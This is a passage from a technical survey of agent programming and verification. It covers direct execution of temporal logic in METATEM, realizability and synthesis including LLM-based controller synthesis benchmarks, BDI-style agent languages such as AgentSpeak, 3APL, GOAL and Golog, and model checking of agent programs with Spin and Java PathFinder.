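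The bound must grow exponentially with the size of the specification if it is never to cut off an obligation that could still be satisfied. For example, step clauses can describe a ten-digit binary counter, which takes 1,023 steps to go from all zeros to all ones. An obligation that only the final value satisfies has to wait for all of those steps. With 30 digits, the wait is over a billion steps.

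The check must also track each obligation separately. Suppose A and B both send requests in every state and the printer never goes down. The manager serves them alternately, so the same state and non-empty list recur every second step, although both clients keep getting grants. The Liverpool report describes the check as looking for a repeated combination of state and list, which on a literal reading would reject this good run. Fisher (2006), in *METATEM*, instead measures how long an obligation has been continuously outstanding, which avoids wrongly rejecting the run.

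Backtracking can even discover a plan, though slowly. By default the interpreter leaves a proposition false if nothing requires it to be true. With the four cleaning clauses above, it therefore begins without suction, finds that clean1 is impossible in the next state, and goes on like this until the bound runs out. Only then does it return and try suck1. The programmer can avoid the wait by adding

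¬clean1 → F suck1,

which makes suction an obligation in its own right. The agent then sucks in state 1 and has a clean room in state 2. Fisher uses the same technique for an agent writing a paper, whose unfinished paper creates subgoals to complete the text and the bibliography. Programmers who want prompt behaviour thus end up writing advice about how to reach each goal, much as they do in SimpleAPL's planning rules.

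### What the proofs cover

Fisher takes the main theorem about METATEM from earlier work with Barringer and others. According to the theorem, if the interpreter tries the oldest obligations first, it generates a model of a finite set of SNF clauses if and only if the set is satisfiable.

The interpreter is sound, meaning that whatever it builds is a model. Each state satisfies the initial and step clauses by construction, and the loop check prevents any obligation from staying on the list forever. The interpreter is also complete, meaning that it finds a model whenever one exists. Because n propositions allow at most 2ⁿ states, it cannot spend forever on a branch that leads to no model, and backtracking eventually takes it to choices that produce one.

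The proof assumes that the interpreter can make every choice itself and can undo any choice. The first assumption fails for the printer manager, because the interpreter doesn't control whether the printer works. The specification is satisfiable because there are runs in which the printer works, but if the printer goes down permanently, no interpreter can answer the requests. Satisfiability therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent can meet its specification in every possible environment.

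The theorem also covers only propositional logic. Fisher's larger examples use variables, as in "if you detect X, eventually explore X". In full first-order temporal logic, no proof system can derive all the valid formulas, and no execution method can build a model for every satisfiable one. The options Fisher saw were to restrict the logic until a complete method exists or, as in METATEM, to execute the full logic and accept that the interpreter may fail to build a model.

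Other languages took the first option and restricted the logic. In TEMPLOG, a temporal logic programming language related to Prolog, F cannot appear in a rule's conclusion, so a rule cannot create an open-ended obligation. TEMPURA executes a fragment of interval temporal logic that has neither F nor "or". Its programs are deterministic and need no backtracking. Both languages exclude the clauses that cause problems in METATEM, but those are also the clauses that let a designer leave decisions to the agent.

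Even for propositional specifications, a working interpreter may not achieve what the theorem guarantees. The first METATEM implementation, written in Prolog, checked for loops, which required storing much, and sometimes all, of the run's history. Fisher acknowledges that later languages in the family usually omit this check. Without it, an interpreter that chose start_fails could extend that run indefinitely, and the car would never move.

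### Agents that send messages

Concurrent METATEM runs several such programs at once. Each agent has an interface that lists the messages it can receive and the messages it can send. For the printer manager this would be:

```
manager
  in:  reqA, reqB, down
  out: grantA, grantB
```

Messages are ordinary propositions. When the manager makes grantA true, it also broadcasts grantA to all the other agents, and any agent with grantA on its "in" list sets its own copy to true. Propositions on neither list stay private. The agents can move from state to state in step or each at its own pace.

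Fisher also gives the combined system a logical meaning. For two agents that run in step, this meaning is the conjunction of their specifications and a formula describing how messages travel. Each proposition is labelled with its agent's name, so p in agent 1 and p in agent 2 are different propositions. When agents run at their own pace, one may take several steps between two steps of another, so Fisher switches to a temporal logic in which time is the real numbers.

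The interpreter can undo an agent's private choices without consequences, but it cannot backtrack past a broadcast, because other agents may already have acted on the message. In the table above, the manager could not reconsider state 1 after telling A to go ahead.

In the car example, the agent also broadcasts "here we go!" after the engine has started and the car is moving. In the next state, it must choose between start_fails and moving. It tries start_fails, runs into difficulties and backtracks to moving. It can backtrack because it made this choice after the broadcast. If moving had also been impossible, the agent would have been stuck, even if a different choice before the broadcast would have led to a valid run. The completeness theorem therefore does not carry over to agents that communicate, and Fisher accepts that completeness is lost in general.

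A planning rule may require a long search while a reaction rule requires an immediate message, and sending the message cuts the search short. Fisher suggests either creating a second agent to do the planning, or writing the specification so that the agent sends no messages until its search has finished. With the second approach, the agent alternates between searching privately and sending messages that commit it.

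Broadcasting also becomes inefficient when there are many agents. Later versions organise agents into groups and restrict each message to members of the sender's groups. These groups can overlap and change during a run.

### Goals as obligations

A basic METATEM agent has propositions and obligations but no explicit attitudes. *Implementing BDI-like Systems by Direct Execution* (Fisher, 1997) combines Concurrent METATEM with elements of the BDI framework to narrow the gap between BDI theory and working systems. It adds a belief operator, with the usual possible-worlds semantics, and a way for the agent to rank its goals.

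Fisher represents desires and intentions as eventualities, which the interpreter can already execute, so they need no new operators. An agent that wants room 1 to be clean has F clean1 on its list. An agent can also have conflicting desires without contradiction, since F p and F ¬p are both true if p is true at one time and false at another.

Fisher notes that this departs from Bratman. Desires and intentions now differ only in their place on the list of obligations, with intentions near the front. An agent also cannot give up a goal it believes to be impossible, which Cohen and Levesque's definition allows. An obligation leaves the list only when the agent fulfils it or when backtracking removes the choice that created it.

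Between one state and the next, the agent can reorder its list using a priority function, which the programmer supplies. Fisher's example is an agent with four goals:

[be_famous, sleep, eat_lunch, make_lunch]

A first reordering puts the goals in order of importance and moves eat_lunch ahead of sleep. A second takes account of what the agent knows how to do. The agent has no plan for becoming famous, so that goal goes to the end, and it can't eat lunch before making it, so make_lunch goes to the front:

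[make_lunch, eat_lunch, sleep, be_famous]

The first reordering resembles the step from desires to intentions in a BDI agent, and the second resembles the choice of how to act on those intentions. The reordering function can be any Prolog code and can use the history of the run. It affects which model the interpreter builds, but the clauses still determine what counts as a model. Priorities stay compatible with direct execution because the interpreter sorts a finite list and then continues as before, without reasoning about preferences in the logic.

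A later version lets the specification itself include preferences between pairs of goals. In an application to museum guides, a visitor's handheld agent has essentially one rule, that it will eventually look at any exhibit it can see unless one of its interest groups excludes that exhibit. Preferences, most of them from those groups, determine the order. Pairwise preferences are convenient but can form a cycle, with goal 1 ahead of goal 2, goal 2 ahead of goal 3 and goal 3 ahead of goal 1. Fisher leaves the specification's writer to avoid such cycles.

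### When reordering is safe

The completeness theorem assumed that the interpreter tries the oldest outstanding obligations first, and a priority function can violate that condition. The Liverpool report replaces it with a weaker condition called fairness. A reordering strategy is fair if, whenever an obligation remains outstanding for infinitely many steps, the interpreter eventually starts trying it continually. With any fair strategy, the interpreter still generates a model if and only if the clauses are satisfiable.

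Attempting the oldest obligations first is fair. The obligations ahead of any given one either succeed and leave the list or fail forever. An obligation that fails doesn't block those behind it, because it adds no constraints on the next state.

Fisher compares strategies using a planetary rover that can explore minerals or water but not both at once. Each time the rover detects one of them, it takes on an obligation to explore it. The two runs below have the same clauses and inputs and differ only in the priority function.

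| State | Detected | Oldest first: explores | Minerals first: explores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | mineral, water | nothing | nothing |
| 1 | mineral, water | mineral | mineral |
| 2 | mineral, water | water | mineral |
| 3 | mineral | mineral | mineral |
| 4 | water | water | mineral |
| 5 | nothing | mineral | water |
| 6 | nothing | water | nothing |

Both runs clear the list only because the detections stop. If the rover detected minerals in every state, the minerals-first strategy would never get to the water. Each step would still obey the clauses, but the infinite run would not be a model of the specification. The minerals-first strategy is therefore unfair, and the theorem does not apply to it.

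The rover also detected water four times, and in the minerals-first run a single exploration in state 5 was enough for all four detections. F requires the event to happen only once, however many times the requirement arises. If a designer wants a separate exploration for each detection, the specification has to give each detection its own proposition.

The programmer is responsible for fairness, because the interpreter accepts any function without checking whether it is fair. A rover designer may want an unfair function, for instance if minerals matter more than water. The designer then has to show in another way that the rover will reach the water, using, for example, a limit on how often minerals turn up.

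### Limits on belief

The Liverpool report deliberately leaves out belief, so its theorem covers only time and goals. Adding belief brings back the problem of logical omniscience, and nested beliefs make it worse. To predict what a teammate will do, an agent may have to simulate the teammate's beliefs, including those about others, and a series of future states within each of these beliefs.

Fisher and Ghidini (1999), in *Programming Resource-Bounded Deliberative Agents*, replaced possible worlds with separate stores of formulas called contexts. One context holds an agent's basic beliefs. Another holds what the agent thinks a teammate believes, a third holds what it thinks that teammate believes about someone else, and so on. Agent i believes p in one context exactly when p is true in the context or contexts that represent i's beliefs one level down. Because the levels are separate, the interpreter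 can stop at a chosen depth, where it sets every further belief formula to false.

In Fisher and Ghidini's football example, player A1 has the ball and can shoot or pass to A2. A1 believes that a shot might score. It also believes that if it passes, A2 would pass to A3, and that A2 believes A3 would be likely to score. A1 prefers a likely goal to a possible one, so it passes if the interpreter has enough depth to explore A2's beliefs and, within them, A3's. Near the end of the game, the clauses about the game are the same but the depth is one, so the interpreter never reaches those beliefs and A1 shoots.

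The proposition belief_bound(k) represents the depth and holds for exactly one value of k in each state. Step clauses can therefore change the depth as the agent runs, for example by lowering it when there is danger. A similar bound limits how many future states the agent simulates inside a belief context.

These bounds stop an agent from reasoning forever about what others believe, but they can also alter its conclusions. Every belief formula is false at the bottom level, so its negation is true there. Suppose a clause makes A1 shoot if A2 does not believe that A3 is free. If the search stops before the interpreter examines A2's beliefs, that condition holds by default and A1 shoots, even if a deeper search would have shown that A2 does believe A3 is free.

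## What does direct execution cost, and what does it guarantee?

Programmers usually turn a formal specification into code in stages. At each stage they add detail, and they should prove that the new version still satisfies the previous one. Fisher gives avoiding these proofs as one reason to execute temporal logic directly. METATEM executes the specification itself, so there is no separate program that could disagree with it.

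### What a successful run guarantees

Let φ be the specification and σ the infinite sequence of states that the interpreter builds. If the interpreter never fails, σ satisfies φ and therefore everything that follows logically from φ. This guarantee is about the whole infinite run, so some obligations may still be outstanding after any finite number of steps.

The guarantee depends on the interpreter being correct, but this has to be shown only once, not for each agent. Like the proof about the rover with the faulty sensor, the guarantee does not cover the machinery. When METATEM makes suck1 true, it changes a value in memory, and other software has to start the motor.

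The survey *Intelligent Agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) gives a stronger guarantee for Concurrent METATEM, that the agent will satisfy its specification if it is possible to do so. The printer manager is a counterexample because its printer may never come back up.

### Properties nobody wrote down

The printer manager's seven clauses require it to answer every request, but they also allow it to grant the printer to a client that has not requested it. METATEM makes no such grants, because it leaves propositions false by default. A different interpreter could make grantA true in state 1 without any request and still satisfy all seven clauses. The property "A gets the printer only after requesting it" therefore holds in METATEM's runs but does not follow from the specification.

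Each run is only one model of φ, so observing it does not show what holds in the others. To find out whether a property ψ follows from φ, the designer has to check whether φ ∧ ¬ψ is satisfiable. Here, a run with an unrequested grant satisfies it. The designer can add ψ to the specification and have the interpreter enforce it, as long as φ ∧ ψ has a model.

The interpreter also executes mistakes faithfully. The cleaning specification in the previous section contained the clause

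clean1 → X clean1,

which means that a clean room stays clean forever. Suppose a dog with muddy paws walks in after the first suction. The interpreter keeps clean1 true and the agent never cleans the room again, although every state satisfies every clause. If the designer connects clean1 to a dust sensor instead, the sensor's report contradicts the clause and the interpreter fails. It cannot backtrack to a better choice, because letting the dog in was not one of its choices.

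### Reasoning while the agent acts

A METATEM agent reasons logically between one state and the next. Even choosing the truth values for a single state can be hard, because the step clauses can impose any set of disjunctions on it. Satisfying them all is the propositional satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. Backtracking through earlier states makes execution harder still, and Fisher puts execution of the full propositional temporal logic in the same class as LTL satisfiability, which is PSPACE-complete.

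Fisher replies that worst cases need not be typical. Prolog also executes a logic that takes a lot of computation to reason with, and it became practical because its designers specialised the proof method and accepted some execution rules that have no logical meaning. Similarly, many common temporal patterns run fairly efficiently in METATEM.

Unlike TEMPURA, TOKIO, an extension of Prolog with interval temporal logic, keeps both F and "or". It restricts the logic to finite intervals instead, so its step-by-step construction always has an endpoint. Finite intervals are adequate for two of its applications, simulating circuits and prototyping user interfaces, but not for a robot that has to keep a building clean indefinitely.

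Even a faster interpreter could not undo an agent's broadcasts or physical actions. Suppose a robot has enough charge to vacuum the hall or to drive to its socket, but not both, and its specification includes F charged. If the interpreter chooses to vacuum, it will later find that it cannot satisfy F charged. It can backtrack in memory and choose the socket instead, but the robot no longer has enough charge to drive there.

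The interpreter could search ahead before it acts, but it would have to assume what the sensors will report and what other agents will do. A plan that works for one sequence of inputs may fail for another.

### Specifications that no agent can satisfy

A specification is realizable if some agent can satisfy it whatever its environment does. This is a stronger condition than being satisfiable, as a very small example shows. Let the agent control p and the environment control e, and let the specification be

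p ↔ X e.

In words, p is true now if and only if e is true in the next state. The agent has to choose p first:

| Agent's choice now | Environment's choice next | Is p ↔ X e true? |
|---|---|---|
| p | e | yes |
| p | ¬e | no |
| ¬p | e | no |
| ¬p | ¬e | yes |

The specification is satisfiable, because two of the four rows satisfy it. But whichever value the agent picks, the environment can reply with the value that makes the formula false, and no amount of computing power would prevent this. In the lecture course *Verification and Synthesis of Reactive Programs*, Pnueli (2006) said that realizing a similar specification "requires clairvoyance".

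The difficulty disappears if the system and the environment swap variables. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) describes a system that must grant a request in the step after it arrives, and at no other time. With r for the request and g for the grant, this is G(r ↔ X g). Apart from the G, it has the same form as the impossible specification, but now the environment moves first, so the system can satisfy it by remembering whether a request arrived in the previous step. Who controls which variable affects a formula's realizability but not its satisfiability.

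In *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems*, Abadi, Lamport and Wolper treat a specification as a game between system and environment. The system wins if the resulting behaviour satisfies the specification, and the specification is realizable exactly when the system has a winning strategy. They trace the kind of unrealizability that concerns them to specifications that constrain something the implementer cannot control.

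For a safety property, which forbids some bad event, one can look for a sequence in which the environment causes the event. Properties that require something good to happen eventually are more difficult. The printer manager's specification is unrealizable because the printer may stay down forever, yet no particular moment of downtime violates it. A designer can repair it by stating an assumption:

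G F ¬down → φ.

The manager must satisfy φ if the printer is up infinitely often. A manager that keeps a queue and grants the printer to the client at the front whenever it can satisfies this version. Such assumptions need care when the agent can make them false. A robot required to clean "provided that its battery is charged infinitely often" could satisfy its specification by never charging.

Designers usually know something about the environment, so Abadi and colleagues considered a weaker condition than success in every environment. Under this condition, the implementer knows in advance exactly how a deterministic environment will behave. They proved that the two conditions are equivalent for a very broad class of specifications, including those one would normally write in temporal logic. So if a specification of this kind is unrealizable, there is one fixed environment in which every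 agent fails. For p ↔ X e, that environment always sets e to the opposite of the previous p, and even an agent that knows this rule fails.

### Synthesis moves the reasoning offline

Synthesis constructs a program from the specification before the agent starts. In *The Siren Song of Temporal Synthesis*, Vardi distinguishes programs that transform an input into an output from programs with ongoing computations, such as operating systems and robots. For the first kind, one can prove that every acceptable input has a suitable output and extract the program from the proof. An ongoing program has to respond to each input before it receives the next.

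Early work on temporal logic overlooked this difference. Pnueli reports that Pierre Wolper and Allen Emerson both concluded around 1981 that a specification is realizable if and only if it is satisfiable, and that they extracted programs from satisfying models. For the printer manager, such a model may fix when the clients send requests as well as when they receive grants. The extracted program then works only if the clients send their requests at those times.

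Pnueli and Roni Rosner required the program to work against every environment, including a hostile one. Their approach looks for a tree of states in which every possible input has a branch, and every path satisfies the specification. With a single input e, the tree has to satisfy the CTL* formula

A φ ∧ AG(EX e ∧ EX ¬e).

The second half ensures that the environment can always make e either true or false next. For φ = (p ↔ X e), no such tree exists, because the root has one value of p but has a successor where e is true and another where e is false, so a path through one of them violates φ. This encoding reduces realizability in linear-time logic to satisfiability in a richer branching-time logic.

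In 1989, Pnueli and Rosner proved that synthesis from LTL is 2EXPTIME-complete, so its worst-case time is doubly exponential in the length of the specification. Pnueli explains that the automaton recognising the runs that satisfy a formula can be exponentially larger than the formula. That automaton is nondeterministic, so its choices can depend on what happens later. An agent has to act without knowing the future, so the algorithm must convert the automaton into a deterministic one, which can add a second exponential.

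In return, the synthesized controller only has to look up its next output and state, and the designer learns before deployment whether the specification is realizable. But changing the specification means running the synthesis again, whereas a METATEM programmer can use a priority function to reorder an agent's goals during a run.

Pnueli and Rosner's result gave synthesis a reputation for being intractable. By 2006 Pnueli thought this reputation was undeserved, because the resulting game can be solved in time n³ for a very large class of specifications that arise in practice. Here n is the size of the game, which may be exponentially larger than the specification.

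### What synthesis tools can do now

Researchers compare synthesis tools on the benchmarks of SYNTCOMP, an annual competition. SemML 2.0 translates an LTL formula into an automaton and solves the resulting game, but is designed to avoid building the whole automaton. Each state has a label describing what remains to be satisfied, and a machine-learning model uses the labels to choose which part to explore next. A poor choice slows the tool but doesn't affect correctness, since the tool stops only when the part it has built is enough to determine the winner.

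Křetínský and colleagues ran it on 1,585 specifications, with a 30-minute limit for each. It decided realizability for 1,412 of them. In 1,375 cases it also produced a circuit, either a controller or, for an unrealizable specification, a strategy by which the environment wins. Such a strategy can show a designer which assumption is missing. The benchmarks vary in difficulty. Every tool in the comparison solved 924 of them in under ten seconds, but no tool solved the hardest 128 within the time limit.

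Language models now offer another way to find controllers. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 one attempt at each of 433 realizable specifications and checked the answers with a model checker. GPT-5 solved 229. The conventional tool ltlsynt produced solutions for 396, averaging 4.6 seconds on those it solved, against 107 seconds for GPT-5. The experiment limited how much the model could reason and gave it no feedback on its mistakes.

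Two months later, *Natural Synthesis* (2026) reported much better results from a newer model, GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting. The model wrote each controller in Verilog, a language for hardware design, or wrote an environment strategy if it classified the specification as unrealizable. A model checker then either confirmed the answer or returned a run that violated the specification, in which case GPT-5.5 tried again.

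| Method | Specifications solved |
|---|---|
| ltlsynt, winner of the 2025 competition | 1,297 of 1,586 |
| GPT-5.5, first attempt | 1,392 of 1,586 |
| GPT-5.5, after up to two rounds of feedback | 1,467 of 1,586 |

The comparison omits SemML 2.0, whose 1,375 circuits reduce the lead considerably, though the two experiments used different time limits and hardware. *Natural Synthesis* also lists the earlier GPT-5 result as 229 of 1,586, although Egolf and colleagues attempted only 433.

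Writing code can help when a state table would be too large. In one benchmark, a detector receives signals from 27 clients and must report when all of them have finished since its last report. It has to remember which clients have finished, so an explicit table would need about 2²⁷ (134 million) states. A Verilog design stores that record in a single 27-bit register and takes about 20 lines.

The same method can produce a design for any number of clients, although this problem is undecidable in general. *Natural Synthesis* checked these designs for particular numbers of clients, up to the largest in the competition. A design that passes is correct at those sizes but not proven correct at every size.

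These results make synthesis a practical alternative to direct execution for many propositional specifications, despite the worst-case bound. A conventional tool guarantees correctness by deriving the controller from the specification, whereas a language model's answer has no guarantee until the model checker has passed it. None of the benchmarks uses operators for belief, goals or intentions, so they provide little evidence of how well either method would handle a full agent logic.

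### Languages that execute less logic

Most agent programmers use languages that run neither arbitrary temporal formulas nor synthesized controllers. Two early examples, Yoav Shoham's AGENT0 and Becky Thomas's PLACA, each came with its own logic. In AGENT0, rules create commitments in response to messages and beliefs, and PLACA adds planning. But Wooldridge and Jennings object that the relationship between logic and programming language is only loosely defined, and that neither language truly executes its logic. A programmer can therefore infer little about an AGENT0 program from a theorem about commitments in the logic, unless somebody also proves that the interpreter obeys the axioms.

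The later languages differ in what they leave out and in how closely they connect programs to logic:

| Language | Left out | What the interpreter runs | Link between program and logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpeak(L) | Temporal operators and accessibility relations | Plans triggered by events | Rao reads beliefs, desires and intentions off the program's state |
| 3APL | The same; the first version also lacks goals that describe states | Plans, and rules that revise them | Precise rules define execution, and any logic has to fit them |
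| GOAL | Temporal operators; stored plans in its basic form | Rules that select actions from beliefs and goals | Belief and goal conditions are logical queries on stored data |
| Golog | Desires and intentions; sensing in its basic form | Programs with open choices, resolved by search | A program abbreviates a logical formula, and running it means finding a proof |

An AgentSpeak(L) plan for the cleaning agent might be

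```
+!clean1 : room2 & battery <- moveL; suck.
```

This plan applies when the agent acquires the goal of cleaning room 1 and believes that it is in room 2 and that its battery is charged. The interpreter puts the plan on an intention stack and carries it out. The language definition does not specify how the interpreter chooses among several events, applicable plans or intentions.

The AgentSpeak(L) goal !clean1 looks like F clean1 but works more like a procedure call. It counts as finished when its plan finishes, even if the agent still does not believe the room is clean. METATEM would keep F clean1 on its list of outstanding obligations. To get the same behaviour in AgentSpeak(L), the programmer has to write a plan that checks the result and tries again if the room is not clean.

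Koen Hindriks and his colleagues designed 3APL around plans that the agent can revise. If the agent has the plan {moveL; suck} but discovers that it is already in room 1, a rule can replace the plan with {suck}. The rule changes only the part of the plan that remains, so the programmer can handle surprises without undoing past actions. In the original language, a goal was a program to carry out. A later version added goals that describe desired states, like those of the SimpleAPL cleaning agent.

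GOAL, also led by Hindriks, makes such goals central. Its agents use rules to choose actions based on their current beliefs and goals, and the programmer can choose the language for representing facts, such as Prolog. By default, an agent keeps a goal until it believes that it has completely achieved it. This resembles Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal, without the clause that lets an agent drop a goal it believes is impossible.

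Keeping a goal does not ensure progress towards it. Consider four rules for a cleaning agent with a charged battery:

```
if goal(clean1), bel(room1, battery) then suck.
if goal(clean1), bel(room2, battery) then moveL.
if goal(clean2), bel(room2, battery) then suck.
if goal(clean2), bel(room1, battery) then moveR.
```

In room 1 the agent may suck or move right, and in room 2 it may suck or move left. If the program leaves these choices open, the agent can move back and forth forever without cleaning either room or dropping either goal. The SimpleAPL agent avoids this because it must finish {moveR; suck} before adopting another plan. A GOAL programmer can avoid it by ordering the rules, and can also prove properties of GOAL programs in a logic designed for them.

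Golog, which Hector Levesque, Raymond Reiter and colleagues introduced in 1997, has the closest connection to logic of the four. It uses the situation calculus, a form of first-order logic in which a situation is a history of actions. Axioms specify when each action is possible and how it changes the facts. For example, room 1 is clean after an action if it was clean before or if the action was suction in room 1. A program can leave decisions open:

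```
while not (clean1 and clean2) do
    (suck | moveR | moveL | charge)
```

The vertical bars mean "choose one". To run the program, the interpreter searches for a proof that some sequence of actions completes it, and the proof supplies the sequence. One such sequence is suck, moveR, charge, suck.

The standard interpreter, written in Prolog, would not find it, because Prolog tries the choices in order and goes as deep as it can before backtracking. After the first suction the battery is flat, so the interpreter tries moveR, then moveL, then moveR again, and never reaches charge. The programmer has to narrow the choices, perhaps by writing out the whole sequence. Golog allows anything from an open search to an ordinary program, but the logical definition alone doesn't ensure that the search will end.

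The basic Golog interpreter finishes its search before the agent acts, so it can backtrack without undoing any actions. But it relies on the axioms to predict every effect, and its Prolog implementation assumes complete information about the initial situation. A successor, IndiGolog, acts while it runs the program and can use what it senses along the way. Programmers mark the parts of a program where the interpreter should search ahead before committing to an action.

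## How is an agent program turned into a finite model and checked?

A model checker has to cover every run that an agent's program allows, whereas METATEM and Golog look for one acceptable run. The cleaning agent has so few runs that a reader can check them by hand.

### The cleaning agent's state graph

A configuration of a SimpleAPL agent consists of its beliefs, its goals and its unfinished plans. If the cleaning agent finishes each plan before adopting another, it can reach eight configurations in which no plan is in progress:

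| Configuration | Location | Battery | Clean rooms | Goals left | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | room 1 | charged | none | clean1, clean2 | suck (to 1a), or moveR; suck (to 1b) |
| 1a | room 1 | flat | room 1 | clean2 | moveR; charge (to 2a) |
| 1b | room 2 | flat | room 2 | clean1 | charge (to 2b) |
| 2a | room 2 | charged | room 1 | clean2 | suck (to 3a) |
| 2b | room 2 | charged | room 2 | clean1 | moveL; suck (to 3b) |
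| 3a | room 2 | flat | both | none | charge (to 4) |
| 3b | room 1 | flat | both | none | moveR; charge (to 4) |
| 4 | room 2 | charged | both | none | nothing |

The agent has a choice only at the start, so there are two runs. No rule applies in configuration 4 because the agent has no goals left and its battery is charged. Temporal logic describes infinite runs, so the modeller adds a transition from configuration 4 to itself.

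The property to check is AF (B clean1 ∧ B clean2). The checker first marks the configurations where the agent believes that both rooms are clean, which are 3a, 3b and 4. It then repeatedly marks any configuration whose successors are all marked. This adds 2a and 2b, then 1a and 1b, and finally 0. Since 0 is the starting configuration, the property is true. Each run needs three plans to reach the belief that both rooms are clean, which agrees with the formula about vac³.

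When a property is false, the graph provides a counterexample. For example, the claim that the agent never believes room 2 is clean before it believes room 1 is clean, or G(B clean2 → B clean1), fails in state 1b. The path from state 0 to state 1b shows the programmer how the failure arises.

The table leaves out the configurations partway through a plan. Alechina and colleagues count adopting a plan, testing a condition and performing an action as separate transitions, which brings the total to 27 configurations. The extra 19 can change whether a property holds. In all eight rows of the table, if the agent believes it is in room 2, it also believes that at least one room is clean. But an agent that begins with the plan for room 2 moves right before it has cleaned anything, so for one step it is in room 2 with both rooms dirty. A checker that looked after every action would therefore reject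 a property that a checker looking only between plans would accept.

### The execution strategy is part of the model

The answer also changes if the agent can have several plans in progress. Under the interleaved strategy, the same program has a run that gets stuck:

1. The agent adopts both cleaning plans while it is in room 1. The first becomes {suck} and the second becomes {moveR; suck}.
2. It carries out the first plan. Room 1 is now clean and the battery is flat.
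3. It adopts the charging plan. Since it is still in room 1, this plan becomes {moveR; charge}.
4. It performs moveR from the second cleaning plan and is now in room 2.

Two plans remain. The next action in the cleaning plan is to suck, which requires a charged battery, and the next action in the charging plan is to move right, which requires the agent to be in room 1. Neither condition holds, so both plans are stuck. The agent cannot adopt a new charging plan because the strategy allows only one unfinished plan per rule. Room 2 therefore stays dirty forever, and AF (B clean1 ∧ B clean2) is false.

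A small change to the rules fixes this run. *Reasoning about agent deliberation* (Alechina, Dastani and colleagues, 2010) uses a version of SimpleAPL in which an agent that tries an impossible action drops the plan containing it. The stuck agent would then drop its charging plan, adopt a new one that charges on the spot, and clean room 2.

One example is an agent at home that wants to have breakfast and be at work. It can eat only at home. If it completes one plan at a time and starts with the plan for work, it leaves without eating. If it alternates between the two plans, it can eat before it leaves.

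### AgentSpeak(F)

Such graphs are tedious to draw by hand for larger programs. In *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking* (2006), Bordini, Fisher and colleagues described a set of tools that produce the model automatically from agents written in AgentSpeak. They had published the first of the tools' two translations in 2003.

AgentSpeak programs can have infinitely many states. An agent might keep adding beliefs, for example, or adopt new intentions faster than it completes them. Bordini and colleagues therefore defined AgentSpeak(F), a finite-state version of the language. It allows constants and variables but not nested terms such as next(next(room1)), which could grow without limit. The user also sets bounds on the size of the agent's data:

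- the number of beliefs it can hold at once, and the number of these that share a predicate
- the number of events waiting for a response
- the number of plans in progress
- the number of unread messages
- the number of requested actions that the environment has not yet carried out

A tool could work out three further bounds, such as the number of variables in a plan, by reading the program. The others require a judgement about how the agent will behave. An AgentSpeak version of the cleaning agent would need room for at least four beliefs, because in configuration 4 it believes room2, battery, clean1 and clean2. If the user sets a bound too low, an assertion in the model fails and the check stops, so the tool doesn't silently ignore the runs that exceed the bound.

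The first translation produces a model in Promela, the input language of the LTL model checker Spin. Promela has no strings, so the translator replaces every name with a number. It stores beliefs, events, messages and intentions in Promela's message channels, which serve as lists of limited length. Each plan body becomes a procedure with a counter that records which step comes next.

Consider again the plan

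```
+!clean1 : room2 & battery <- moveL; suck.
```

The model of the agent repeats a cycle with four parts. It first reads a message, if there is one. It then adds and removes beliefs to match what it perceives. Next it takes the oldest event, here +!clean1, and tries the plans in the order the programmer wrote them until it finds one that applies. It adds this plan to the queue of intentions, with the plan's counter at the first step. Finally, it performs one step of the intention at the front of the queue. Here it asks the environment to carry out moveL, advances the counter to suck, and puts the intention at the back of the queue.

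Spin treats each of the four parts of an agent's cycle as indivisible and explores every order in which different agents' parts can occur, which covers agents that run at different speeds. Within one agent, however, the default translation fixes the choices that AgentSpeak(L) leaves open. It takes events oldest first, plans in textual order and intentions in rotation. The cleaning agent's graph, by contrast, included both possible first plans. Checking the default model therefore does not verify an interpreter that chooses differently, although users can write their own selection code into the model.

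The translator derives the agents' part of the model from their programs. Users must also write the environment, a separate process that reads the actions the agents request and updates what they can perceive. This process models things such as floors, batteries and dust.

The second translation produces Java code for the model checker Java PathFinder (JPF). Java has ready-made data structures, so the translation is simpler and most of the bounds are unnecessary, though the user must still keep the data from growing too much. An agent's program can also include ordinary Java code, which JPF can check along with the rest. Checking is slower, however, because JPF works through compiled Java instructions instead of an abstract model.

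### Reading attitudes from the interpreter's data

Spin knows nothing about beliefs or intentions. Bordini and colleagues avoided the problem of accessibility relations by defining each attitude as a condition on the interpreter's data:

- The agent believes p if p is in its belief base.
- It intends p if it has chosen a plan for the goal !p and has not finished it. This includes plans that are waiting for a subgoal.
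- It desires p if it intends p, or if the goal !p is among the events that still need a plan.

Every intention is therefore also a desire. To see how the attitudes change during a run, split the cleaning plan so that reaching room 1 is a subgoal:

```
+!clean1 : room2 & battery <- !reach1; suck.
+!reach1 : room2           <- moveL.
```

| What has just happened | The agent desires | The agent intends |
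|---|---|---|
| The goal clean1 has arrived | clean1 | nothing |
| The agent has chosen the first plan | clean1 | clean1 |
| The first plan has posted the subgoal reach1 | clean1, reach1 | clean1 |
| The agent has chosen the second plan | clean1, reach1 | clean1, reach1 |
| Both plans have finished | nothing | nothing |

With these definitions, the translator can turn a BDI property into an LTL formula about variables in the model, which Spin can already check. For example, in "whenever the agent intends clean1, it eventually believes clean1", the translator replaces "intends clean1" with a test of the intention data and "believes clean1" with a test of the belief data.

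The property language has "always", "eventually", "until" and its dual "release". It omits "next" because Spin's automatic translation covers only LTL formulas without it. "Next" would also be awkward to use, since one reasoning cycle takes several transitions and another agent's steps may fall between them. The language also has an operator Does, which is true when a given action is the next one the environment will carry out.

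Bordini and colleagues tried the method on two robots that clear garbage from a five-by-five grid. Robot r1 searches the grid, picks up any garbage it finds and carries it to r2, which burns it. The gripper may fail, but never more than twice in a row on the same piece. The checks exposed programming errors in early versions. In one error, a plan meant for searching also applied while r1 was carrying something to r2, so r1 reacted to garbage at the wrong time.

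Five of the six properties they listed passed. The one that failed looks harmless:

G(Bel r1 garbage(r1) → F garbage(r2)).

One property to check is that whenever r1 believes there is garbage at its own location, there will eventually be garbage at r2's location. This is false if r1 drops the last piece next to r2 and r2 burns it at once. Until r1 next updates its beliefs, it still believes there is garbage where it is standing, but no garbage will ever appear at r2's location again. The robots have done their job, and the mistake is in the property, which assumes that r1's beliefs are always up to date. A designer who had assumed correct beliefs, as in the SimpleAPL example, would not have found this case.

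### Beliefs about other agents

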